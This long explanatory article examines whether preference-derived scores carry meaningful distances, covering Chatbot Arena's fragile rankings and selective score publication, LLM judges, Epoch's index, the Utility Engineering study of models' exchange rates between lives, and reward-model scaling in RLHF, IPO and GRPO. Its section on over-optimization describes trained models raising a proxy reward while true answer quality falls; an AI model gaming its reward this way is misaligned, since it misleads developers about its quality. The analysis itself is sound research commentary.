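A copy of the board from slightly before November 22 gives margins of error. The leader had 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,273 votes. The second model had 1,522 ± 5 and the third 1,511 ± 6. Arena uses these intervals to calculate a range of possible ranks. A model's worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. The leader's lower limit was 1,516, and only the next two models had upper limits above that, at 1,527 and 1,517, so its rank could have been anywhere from first to third. Farther down, where scores are closer together, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot ranked 24th, with a possible range of 9th to 50th.

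Huang and colleagues also tested whether removing a tiny share of the votes, chosen to disrupt the ranking most, would change which model came first. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a first-order approximation to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, then refitted the whole ranking model without them to check whether the order changed. Every reversal they report is therefore genuine, though the search may have missed others.

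Removing two votes (0.003%) from a public release of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved first place from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, another version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

The same check on other data gave these results:

| Data | Who decided the winner | Results removed to change first place | Share |
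|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | the game | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | the match | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
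| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was by far the most robust of the AI leaderboards. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, while the others rely on prompts and votes from the public. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the study found that rankings are more robust when the scores are farther apart. Close competitors can make a ranking fragile even when every result is sound. In basketball, where results don't depend on voters' judgment, removing 17 games out of more than 100,000 changed the top team.

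The two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied. GPT-4-1106-preview had been in more battles than any other model in the data, so two votes could only have reversed a tiny lead, probably of less than one point. Anyone who looked only at the ranks would have seen a winner, so in this case the estimated gap was more informative because it would have shown that the models were practically equal.

Margins of error don't remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that declare a tie when intervals overlap, and found leaderboards where one model held first place alone until they removed a few votes. They recommend using prompts that better distinguish models, finding better annotators, and asking voters how confident they are. Their data are much older and smaller than the live leaderboard's, so the figure of two votes doesn't apply to today's leader.

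### Choosing which scores to publish

A margin of error accounts for chance in which votes came in, but not for someone picking a score because it was high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that such selection happened on Arena, where some companies tested models privately and published scores selectively. Makers of proprietary models also got more of Arena's data than makers of open ones, which let them fit their models to Arena's voters. Many models disappeared from the site without notice.

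Selective publication inflates scores. A model with about a thousand votes has a margin of error of roughly 19 points. If a company tests ten equally good variants with about a thousand votes each and publishes only the best score, luck alone will raise that score by about 15 points on average, twice the current lead at the top of the board.

Arena still permits the practice. The rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let every company test several unreleased variants, subject to the site's capacity. As safeguards, Arena labels a score "preliminary" if it rests on votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive, and lists the models it retires.

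New votes largely correct for the luck in selective publication, because the chosen variant is scored again. They don't resolve the complaint about data, because Arena still gives companies conversations from the tests of their unreleased models, and a company can use these to learn what Arena's voters like. More votes from the same kind of people wouldn't remove the resulting lead. The lead would accurately reflect how often the model wins on Arena, but it would be a poor guide to how the model does elsewhere.

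### Judges who get the order right and the distances wrong

Collecting votes from people is slow, so developers often ask a language model to choose the better answer. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) compared scores from eight such judges with scores from human votes for 55 models on Arena. Each judge graded both answers in about 25,000 pairs from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity, and the answer with the higher average won.

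The judges ranked the models in mostly the same order as humans did, with correlations between the two rankings of 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the judges' scores differed from the human scores by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. The judges tended to score strong models too high and weak models too low, which made the gaps between them too wide.

Kargi and Salinas trace the error to the step that turns grades into wins, where a win by 9 to 8 counts as much as a win by 8 to 2. A judge who slightly but reliably prefers one AI model will give it nearly all the wins, and the Bradley-Terry model produces a large Elo gap from those wins. Human voters disagree more often, so their votes would produce a smaller gap.

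Their remedy is to keep the size of the difference in grades and convert it into a probability with a logistic curve, so a narrow win might count as 0.55 of a win and a decisive one as 0.95. This cut the average error to 17.9 points.

They then use a method called conformal prediction to put an interval around each estimate. It measures how far the estimates missed for models whose human scores are known, and makes the interval for a new model wide enough to have covered 90% of those misses. The 90% coverage is guaranteed if the new model resembles the earlier ones. Before the correction, typical intervals were 132 to 261 points wide, too wide to separate most models that people would want to compare. The corrected intervals are much narrower, but the estimates are still off by an average of 17.9 points, more than twice the gap between Arena's top two models.

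An ordinary margin of error would not have revealed the mistake, because it shows only how much the result might change if the same judge saw more answers. On Arena-Hard, another leaderboard that uses AI judges, the reported margins were about 2 percentage points, but Kargi and Salinas found that changing the judge moved Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79% to 49% and its rank from second to eighth.

### A scale without voters

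Epoch AI, a research group, tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and doesn't depend on votes. The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A model's predicted result on a benchmark is a logistic function of the steepness times the difference between capability and difficulty, so the benchmark in effect takes the place of the opponent in an Elo system.

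Epoch AI reports that the best model's score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A 14-point lead on Arena would mean a 52% win rate. A 14-point gap on the index has no such direct meaning, because the index's zero and unit are conventions and the effect of 14 points varies by benchmark. Suppose that 14 points triple the odds of a correct answer on some benchmark. If the best model scores 50% now, the best models in the next three years would score 75%, 90% and 96%. Equal yearly rises in the index would therefore produce shrinking gains on the benchmark, of 25, 15 and then 6 percentage points.

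Epoch AI's index is an interval scale, so it can support a claim that progress is twice as fast as before, but not a claim that models become 10% more capable each year. Even the claim that progress is steady depends on reporting log-strengths instead of strengths. If Epoch AI reported the exponential of the index, the same progress would look like accelerating growth.

Benchmarks avoid some of Arena's problems. A correct answer usually earns the same credit regardless of its formatting, and a rare skill can have a benchmark of its own. But the gaps between models still depend on which benchmarks are chosen, much as Arena's gaps depend on its voters and prompts. A large improvement in mathematics will raise a model's score much more on an index with many mathematics tests than on one with few. Benchmarks also need hard questions to measure the gaps between the best models. Once those models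 answer nearly everything correctly, the results can no longer show how far apart they are, just as the Bradley-Terry model can't give a finite score to an item that has never lost.

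## Do choices made by a language model show how much it values things?

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between states of the world, then fit scores to its answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models. It reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, a figure based entirely on answers of "A" or "B".

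### From forced choices to utilities

Each outcome is a short sentence, such as "You receive a kayak" or a report that an asteroid has hit the Earth. The prompt presents two outcomes, asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allows only the answers "A" and "B". In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes and asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They asked about each chosen pair ten times in each order, so each result is the share of 20 answers that favored a given outcome. Their algorithm tended to select pairs whose estimated utilities were close, which makes sense because nearly unanimous choices reveal little about how far apart the utilities are.

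They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model, which gets distances from inconsistency. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Separate variances remove the assumption that all outcomes are equally ambiguous, but they also make the distances depend on a second set of estimates. If a model chooses x over y 84% of the time, the means are one unit apart if the two variances add up to 1, and two units apart if they add up to 4. Comparisons with other outcomes have to settle which it is.

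### Coherence needs only an order

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. GPT-4o did well on both counts. Asked about each pair 20 times, it gave its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time on average. Its choices formed a cycle in about 2.5% of sampled triples, compared with 33% for a baseline that answered at random. Utilities fitted to its choices correctly predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for the baseline.

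Newer models give similar results. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: policies, and lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. Accuracy on held-out pairs ranged from 88.9% to 100% and averaged 94.4%.

These results are good evidence that the models' answers follow a ranking, but no evidence of how far apart the ranked outcomes are. A prediction counts as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean, so applying any increasing function to the means would leave the 92.0% accuracy unchanged.

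Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that coherent preferences determine a utility function that is only "unique up to monotonic transformations", so its scale is ordinal. They add that the numbers place preferences in a space where distance can be analyzed, but those distances come from the bell curve they assume rather than from the ranking.

### How ten lives come to equal one

For exchange rates, each outcome is a quantity of some good, such as N lives saved in a given country. After fitting a utility to every outcome, Mazeika and colleagues draw a curve for each good X:

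U(N units of X) = a ln(N) + b,

with a and b estimated separately for each good. They discard goods that the curve fits badly. The exchange rate is the ratio of the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. If the slopes a differ, this ratio changes with the quantity, and a single figure has to summarize several.

GPT-4o ranked lives in Nigeria highest and lives in the United States lowest among 11 countries. Its exchange rate was also roughly ten Christian lives to one atheist life. The pseudonymous writer Arctotherium (2025) ran similar tests on more models and reported that most valued the lives of white people, men and law enforcers less than other lives, and that Grok was the only egalitarian exception.

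An exchange rate within the tested range doesn't require an interval scale. If ten American lives and one Japanese life have equal utility, they still have equal utility after any increasing transformation of the utilities. Economists' indifference curves are ordinal for the same reason. The ten is a ratio of numbers of lives, which can be counted without measuring utility.

Calculating an exchange rate between X and Y depends on the fitted curve when the tested quantities don't overlap in utility. Suppose 1, 10 and 100 units of X have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and the same quantities of Y have utilities 5, 6 and 7. The choices show only that the model prefers one unit of Y to 100 units of X. Extending X's curve gives a rate of 100,000 units of X to one of Y. If all of Y's utilities are lowered by 1.5, the ranking is unchanged and both curves still fit perfectly, but the rate falls to about 3,200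 to 1.

This problem affects some published figures. Mazeika and colleagues compared individuals using quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year in full health. Their plot of the fitted curves covers amounts from about 0.1 to 10 years, a hundredfold range, but the axis on their plot of exchange rates runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. Any rate beyond 100 to 1 in either direction must come from extending the curves.

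The claim that GPT-4o is selfish has a different weakness, which is that it relies on an ambiguous word. GPT-4o ranked wellbeing for "You" above the same amount for a middle-class American, which is an ordinal result, but "You" could mean the model, the user or an imagined person answering a survey. When outcomes explicitly named an AI agent developed by OpenAI, GPT-4o ranked them well below those for the middle-class American.

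### Do the lotteries confirm the distances?

Choices between lotteries could show how far apart a model's utilities are without an assumption about noise. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with its expected utility, calculated from the utilities of its prizes. The average error was smaller in more capable models, falling from about 1.0 to about 0.3 on a scale from roughly −3 to 3.

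This check can support the scale, because most increasing transformations of the utilities would spoil a good match. If the fitted utilities closely matched expected utilities across many varied lotteries, two different ways of measuring the distances between utilities would agree, which would be a strong reason to treat the utilities as an interval scale.

The lottery check by Mazeika and colleagues shows that larger models treat lotteries more sensibly, but it gives little independent support for the distances between utilities. With prizes two units apart, an error of 0.3 would put an even lottery 35% or 65% of the way between them instead of halfway. The error will also be small whenever the prizes are close in utility, as long as the model ranks the lottery somewhere between them. Mazeika and colleagues report the error only for the original scale. A better test would apply several increasing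 transformations to the utilities and check whether any of them matched the lotteries better, relative to the spread of the transformed values.

It gives even less support for the exchange rates. The experiments on lives involved no lotteries, and even confirming an interval scale wouldn't show that a logarithmic curve continues beyond the quantities tested.

### What changes when the question changes

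GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities depends on which answers the question allows. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked it to compare lives in different countries. Its answers ranked some nationalities above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but treated the lives as equal on a five-point scale with one. They also gave five models 180 survey questions, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

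Mazeika and colleagues partly answer the worry about forced choice by arguing that models without a preference tend to pick the same letter every time. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. When the amount was $10,000 it consistently took the money, and when it was $1,000 it consistently took the car. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and this made the utilities fit better across many models.

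Averaging cancels out tie-breaking by position, but not by nationality. A model that was indifferent between Japanese and American lives, but always chose the Japanese when forced to pick, would appear to have a strong preference. However, tie-breaking can't explain an exchange rate of ten to one, because such a model would still save eleven Americans rather than ten Japanese. Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers of lives, so their result is harder to dismiss than a forced choice between equal numbers would be.

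A neutral answer may also mean that the model has no settled preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models with "equal preference" and "depends" among the permitted answers. When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of these two between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "Depends" differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent should come to prefer either option after a small improvement to it. The car example doesn't show whether GPT-4o would do so, because $1,000 and $10,000 are large changes. It only places the car's price within a tenfold range.

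Wording can have even larger effects. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%, across 3,280 responses from several model families. In a Thurstonian model with the same noise for both wordings, this change would shift the gap between the options by 2.2 standard deviations and reverse their order. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports a similar reversal on a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. GPT-4o had rarely given the utilitarian answer in an earlier study, but gave it 99% to 100% of the time after a rewording meant to remove effects of framing and memorization.

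Neither study used the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, but Mazeika and colleagues tested their own questions for robustness. They translated them into other languages, changed the spelling, the option labels and the phrasing, and placed them after long passages of computer code. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable under mild changes. But across outcomes as varied as kayaks, asteroids and tax policies, the correlation can be high even when an exchange rate changes a lot. If multiplying the number of lives by ten adds half a unit of utility, a shift of only 0.3 units in one country's curve changes its exchange rate by a factor of four.

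The prompt also doesn't state that choosing one group means letting the other die. It only asks which of two observations implies a better world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model judges an observation against its own assumed starting point. A model that believes cancer has already been cured, for example, may give little utility to news of a cure. They found little distortion in practice, and they were mainly concerned about comparisons between models. But because the prompt leaves the alternative unstated, it is risky to read the exchange rates as decisions about whom to save.

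### Do models work harder for what they rank highly?

If a model's utilities measured how much it cares about outcomes, one might expect it to work harder for outcomes with high utility. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking models to enter a competition with essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries from the two versions without seeing the promises.

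Work done for the high-utility outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Larger utility gaps didn't lead to higher win rates. Telling the models directly to make an effort produced a win rate of 76.8%, so they had room to improve. They also responded to the promised consequences in some cases. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work written with no sponsor.

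The result is evidence against treating the utilities as strengths of motivation. They could still be meaningful, since a person can have sincere views about which charity is better and write equally well for both. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility outcome in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The utilities predict some answers outside the forced-choice format, although this test also uses only their order.

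### Which claims survive?

Some claims in *Utility Engineering* depend only on the order of the fitted utilities, while others also depend on the distances between them. A claim depends only on order if it still holds when the utilities are replaced with any increasing function of them, since this preserves their order but can change the distances.

| Claim | What it uses | Survives? |
|---|---|---|
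| Larger models have more transitive preferences | how often choices form cycles | yes |
| Utilities predict held-out choices | order of the means | yes |
| Models name their top-ranked outcome in open questions | order of the means | yes |
| GPT-4o discounts delayed money hyperbolically | sums at which it is indifferent | yes |
| Exchange rates within the tested quantities | points where two utilities are equal | yes, if read off directly |
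| Exchange rates beyond the tested quantities | an extended logarithmic curve | no |
| Each additional life adds less utility | the shape of the curve | no |
| Utilities of lotteries approach expected utilities | distances | no |
| Larger models are more averse to large changes in their values | size of utility differences | no |

A "no" means that the claim is justified only if there is a reason to prefer these utilities to others with the same order. For example, the last row measures how severe a change is by the difference in utility between two outcomes whose order the change would reverse. Utilities with the same order but different spacing could make a mild reversal look severe.

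The qualification about exchange rates matters because Mazeika and colleagues estimated the rates from fitted curves, and a straight-line fit to transformed utilities can give a different rate. Researchers could avoid the curves by holding one Japanese life fixed and raising the number of American lives until the model chose each option equally often. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which gradually changes one option while the other stays fixed and checks whether the odds of choosing the changing option pass 50–50. If the model chose equally often at ten American lives, the ten-to-one rate would hold for that wording of the question without any assumption about noise or the shape of utility.

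## What do reward scores mean once a model is trained on them?

The utilities in *Utility Engineering* only describe a language model's choices, whereas developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model to write answers that score highly. How the training uses these scores determines how much the distances between them matter.

### One comparison per answer

A reward model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a leaderboard, but with far less data on each item. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares the two. Chatbot Arena had collected 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model had been compared more than 26,000 times on average. A preference dataset with 40,000 comparisons may contain 80,000 answers, each compared only once, so no chain of wins and losses connects one pair to another.

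The network connects answers that were never compared, because training on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues represent each answer by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and train a small network to turn embeddings into scores. They prove that with enough comparisons, the differences between scores approach the true differences. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly, that true scores vary smoothly with the embedding, and that annotators are nearly unanimous on few pairs, since such pairs give poor estimates of the difference in score.

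With limited data, the scores also depend on which features the network learns most easily. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, in which the language model's own probabilities serve as the scores, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. The size of the gap between two scores also depends partly on when the developers stop training, because further training on one-sided labels tends to keep widening it. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that the most common practice is to go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

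The scores also include an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 2 could belong to an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. Developers therefore have no reliable cut-off for telling good answers from bad ones, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* points out.

### Picking an answer and training toward it

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so developers could apply any increasing function to them, even a different one for each prompt, without changing which answer wins. The answers A, B and C from the earlier example have strengths of 1, 3 and 27 and log-strengths of 0, 1.10 and 3.30. If the language model is equally likely to write each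 of them, best-of-2 sampling returns C 56% of the time, B 33% and A 11%, whether the reward model scores answers by strength or log-strength.

KL-penalized training uses the distances between rewards, because its best solution weights each answer by e^(reward/β). If β = 1 and two answers start out equally likely, the trained model gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

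These percentages are also the win rates that the same gaps represent in the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 1, the trained model would therefore give the better of two initially equally likely answers as often as people prefer it. A smaller β exaggerates the preference. At β = 0.1, an answer that people prefer 60% of the time would appear 98% of the time. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes the solution as a weighted geometric average of the starting model's probabilities and probabilities derived from the rewards.

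Changing β can compensate for a change in the unit of the rewards, but not for a change in their spacing. With log-strengths as rewards and β = 1, the trained model produces A 3% of the time, B 10% and C 87%. With strengths as rewards, setting β to 10 gives C almost the same share, 86%, but A rises to 6% and B falls to 8%. B is three times as likely as A in the first case and only 1.2 times as likely in the second. The comparisons can't determine whether value corresponds to strength or log-strength, so they can't determine which model is better aligned.

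### Unanimous labels and infinite gaps

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can stop working when labels are unanimous. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between the winning and losing answers is then infinite, and the optimal policy never gives the losing answer, however large the penalty's weight β is.

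Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, three annotators will all choose it in about half of cases. If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 1, a model optimized for the true preference would give the less preferred answer 20% of the time, but a model optimized for the best fit to the unanimous labels would never give it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF avoids the most severe form of this problem because its reward models fit the labels imperfectly, which keeps the gaps between reward scores finite. DPO trains the language model directly on the labels, so it lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early to limit the problem.

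Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win rate, so an answer's reward is its average chance of beating an answer drawn from a fixed model. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty still limits how far training moves the model. Suppose there are two equally likely answers and the first always beats the second. If we count an answer matched against itself as half a win, their rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. The trained model then gives the first answer 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO in one of its training methods and gives the same reason, that DPO's unbounded rewards can overwhelm the KL term.

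IPO still has to assign magnitudes, but it bases them on win rates instead of log-odds. Raising a win rate from 50% to 90% is a slightly smaller improvement than raising it from 99% to 99.9% when measured in log-odds, but 44 times as large when measured in win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that valuing improvements by log-odds may be undesirable, which is reasonable if the aim is to please people more often. But a nearly unanimous preference may also be the one that matters most, and win rates don't measure how much a preference matters either.

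The distances in IPO also depend on which answers serve as opponents. If A, B and C are equally common opponents, the gap from B to C is 1.8 times the gap from A to B. If 80% of the opponents are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, the ratio falls to 1.1.

In practice, IPO trains on labeled pairs without estimating these averages. For each pair, it moves the log-odds of the winner over the loser toward their value in the starting model plus a fixed margin, 1/(2β). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that this margin is the same for every pair and may be too small to reverse the order if the starting model strongly favors the losing answer. Conflicting labels on the same pair do shrink the margin, to 60% of its full size when 80% of the labels agree. But with one label per pair, correcting a spelling error and correcting dangerous medical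 advice get the same margin.

For its Llama 2 models, Meta instead took the spacing between scores from annotators' ratings. Lambert explains that the reward model's loss included a margin, so if the chosen answer was rated 5 and the rejected one 2, their scores had to be 3 points farther apart to achieve the same loss. Treating each rating point as one unit of log-odds is also a convention. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because its benefit diminished as the models grew.

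### When higher scores go with worse answers

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage of training when increasing the reward model's score strictly lowers the true reward. Measuring it requires knowing the true reward, which is difficult with human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and a second reward model, the proxy, learned from those labels. The paper then optimized language models against the proxy and checked their answers with the gold model.

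The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

gain = d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. On this curve, the entire gain is gone by the time the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The 2024 study of methods such as DPO found that the same curve also fit win rates judged by GPT-4, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

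Over-optimization also occurred with best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so wrong distances between scores can't be the whole explanation. The proxy must have ranked some worse answers above better ones. Over-optimization in KL-penalized training also requires such ranking errors, at least for its ideal solution. If the proxy ranked every answer correctly, reducing β would move probability toward better answers, and the true reward could never fall.

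In KL-penalized training, the distance between scores affects how much harm a ranking error causes. Suppose a language model writes a flawed but impressive answer 1% of the time and a sound one otherwise, and the reward model mistakenly scores the flawed answer higher. Training with β = 1 raises the flawed answer's share to 3% if the gap in scores is 1, and to 60% if the gap is 5. Best-of-16 sampling returns the flawed answer 15% of the time in both cases, because that is how often it appears among the 16 samples. A reward model that exaggerates distances is therefore riskier for KL-penalized training than for best-of-n, even if its ranking errors are the same.

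### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, rescales the rewards before using them. The language model writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

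Subtracting the mean removes an arbitrary constant. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit, and with it any information about stakes. Suppose two answers to one prompt differ only in an awkward phrase and score 0 and 0.1, while two answers to a medical prompt, one of them dangerous, score 0 and 10. The advantages are −1 and 1 in both groups.

Vojnovic and Yun point out that GRPO's advantages stay the same if all of a prompt's rewards are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number. GRPO therefore treats each prompt's scores as a separate interval scale, with units that can't be compared between prompts. With groups of two, the advantages depend only on which answer scored higher, so the spacing within a prompt is lost too. Training then raises the model's chance of beating another answer from the current model, much as IPO raises its chance of beating an answer from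 a fixed model.

Larger groups keep some of the spacing but distort it, because the standard deviation depends on which answers are in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied rewards that include a bonus for diversity. With groups of four, dividing by the standard deviation moved the balance that training reaches between two answers from 0.875 to 0.686. A trained model with 9 billion parameters ended up at 0.695.

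*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticized dividing by the standard deviation in training on mathematics, where a program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The standard deviation is small when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Other reinforcement learning methods commonly divide by a standard deviation too, but they usually calculate it across a whole batch of prompts, which doesn't change the prompts' relative weights. The paper proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops both the division by each question's standard deviation and a division by answer length. Dr. GRPO produced shorter answers without losing accuracy, but because it removed both divisions, this result doesn't show the effect of removing the standard deviation alone.

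Bay and Yearick derive the exact weights in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). By their formula, a group of eight answers with one right gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, compared with 44% without the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Across 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raised very easy and very hard problems' share of the total weight from 13.9% to 24.7%. This may be an advantage, since in their simulated training run GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

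The division is harder to justify when reward sizes carry information. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a recommender system whose reward for an item is the share of 40 people who named it. If one list in a group of eight contains an item that one person named, and the other seven contain no named items, that list gets an advantage of about 2.6. It would get the same advantage if all 40 people had named the item. One model's training broke down under this scaling, but another trained normally once the developers controlled the length of its lists, so the example is a worst case.

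*AlphaBet* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that dividing by the standard deviation can lose magnitudes while preserving order. It trained a language model to forecast events, with rewards designed to be highest on average when the model reported its honest probabilities. The division made the reported probabilities too extreme and worsened the forecasts on both scoring rules tested. But the outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often as before.

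Small gaps between the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons may also be mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry-style model. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

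*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division as a way to adapt the size of each training step to the prompt. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of GRPO, including some without the division, in a small test on grade-school mathematics. Their average accuracies ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%. The test used a model with 1 billion parameters and 80 training steps, so it is weak evidence about longer training or about rewards with meaningful sizes.

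GRPO's division can also undo attempts to give some prompts more weight. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes KAPPO, a method that adjusts how hard training pushes on each prompt. If KAPPO multiplies all of a prompt's rewards by the same number, the division cancels the multiplier. KAPPO can instead apply one function to the win rates of all answers. The resulting weights survive the division at first, because win rates are spread about equally widely on every prompt while the trained model still resembles the starting one. Later the spreads diverge, and the division starts to reweight the prompts. Developers who want to keep KAPPO's weights can subtract the mean reward without dividing.

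### Is the correct order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", which means ranking answers in the same order as the true reward. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry model is optional. As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost its comparison, without showing it the competing answer, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

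They tested this in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, and different amounts and qualities of labels. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of annotators and also scored the results. The classifiers generally outperformed Bradley-Terry models, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

These experiments support the argument only for best-of-n sampling, the only use they tested. Each run chose the best of 500 answers, because training a separate language model for every run would have cost too much. Best-of-500 sampling picks the same answer with any two reward models that rank the answers the same way, so the experiments couldn't have detected harm from wrong distances between scores.

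Other uses allow fewer changes to the scores:

| Use of the scores | Changes that leave the result the same | What must be comparable between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | any increasing function, separately for each prompt | nothing |
| GRPO with groups of two | any increasing function, separately for each prompt | nothing |
| GRPO with larger groups | a positive multiple plus a constant, separately for each prompt | nothing |
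| KL-penalized training without the division | adding a constant, separately for each prompt | units |
| One cut-off score for all prompts | any increasing function, the same for all prompts and the cut-off | levels |

Without a KL penalty, the ideal result of training again depends only on the order of the scores. Liu and colleagues note that developers often drop the penalty when a program checks the answers. But the gaps between scores still affect how quickly training reaches that result. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model usually writes.

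Suppose a language model almost always writes one of two mediocre answers, which score 0.50 and 0.51, and very rarely writes an excellent one, which scores 1. The scores rank the answers correctly, but they vary so little across the answers the model usually writes that they give training a weak signal. Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance of the rewards raised to the power −1/3, so making every gap ten times smaller raises the bound about 4.6 times. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would reverse this, but the gap between the two mediocre answers would stay just as small relative to their gap from the excellent one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify the difference between 0.50 and 0.51, which helps if the difference is real and adds noise if it isn't.

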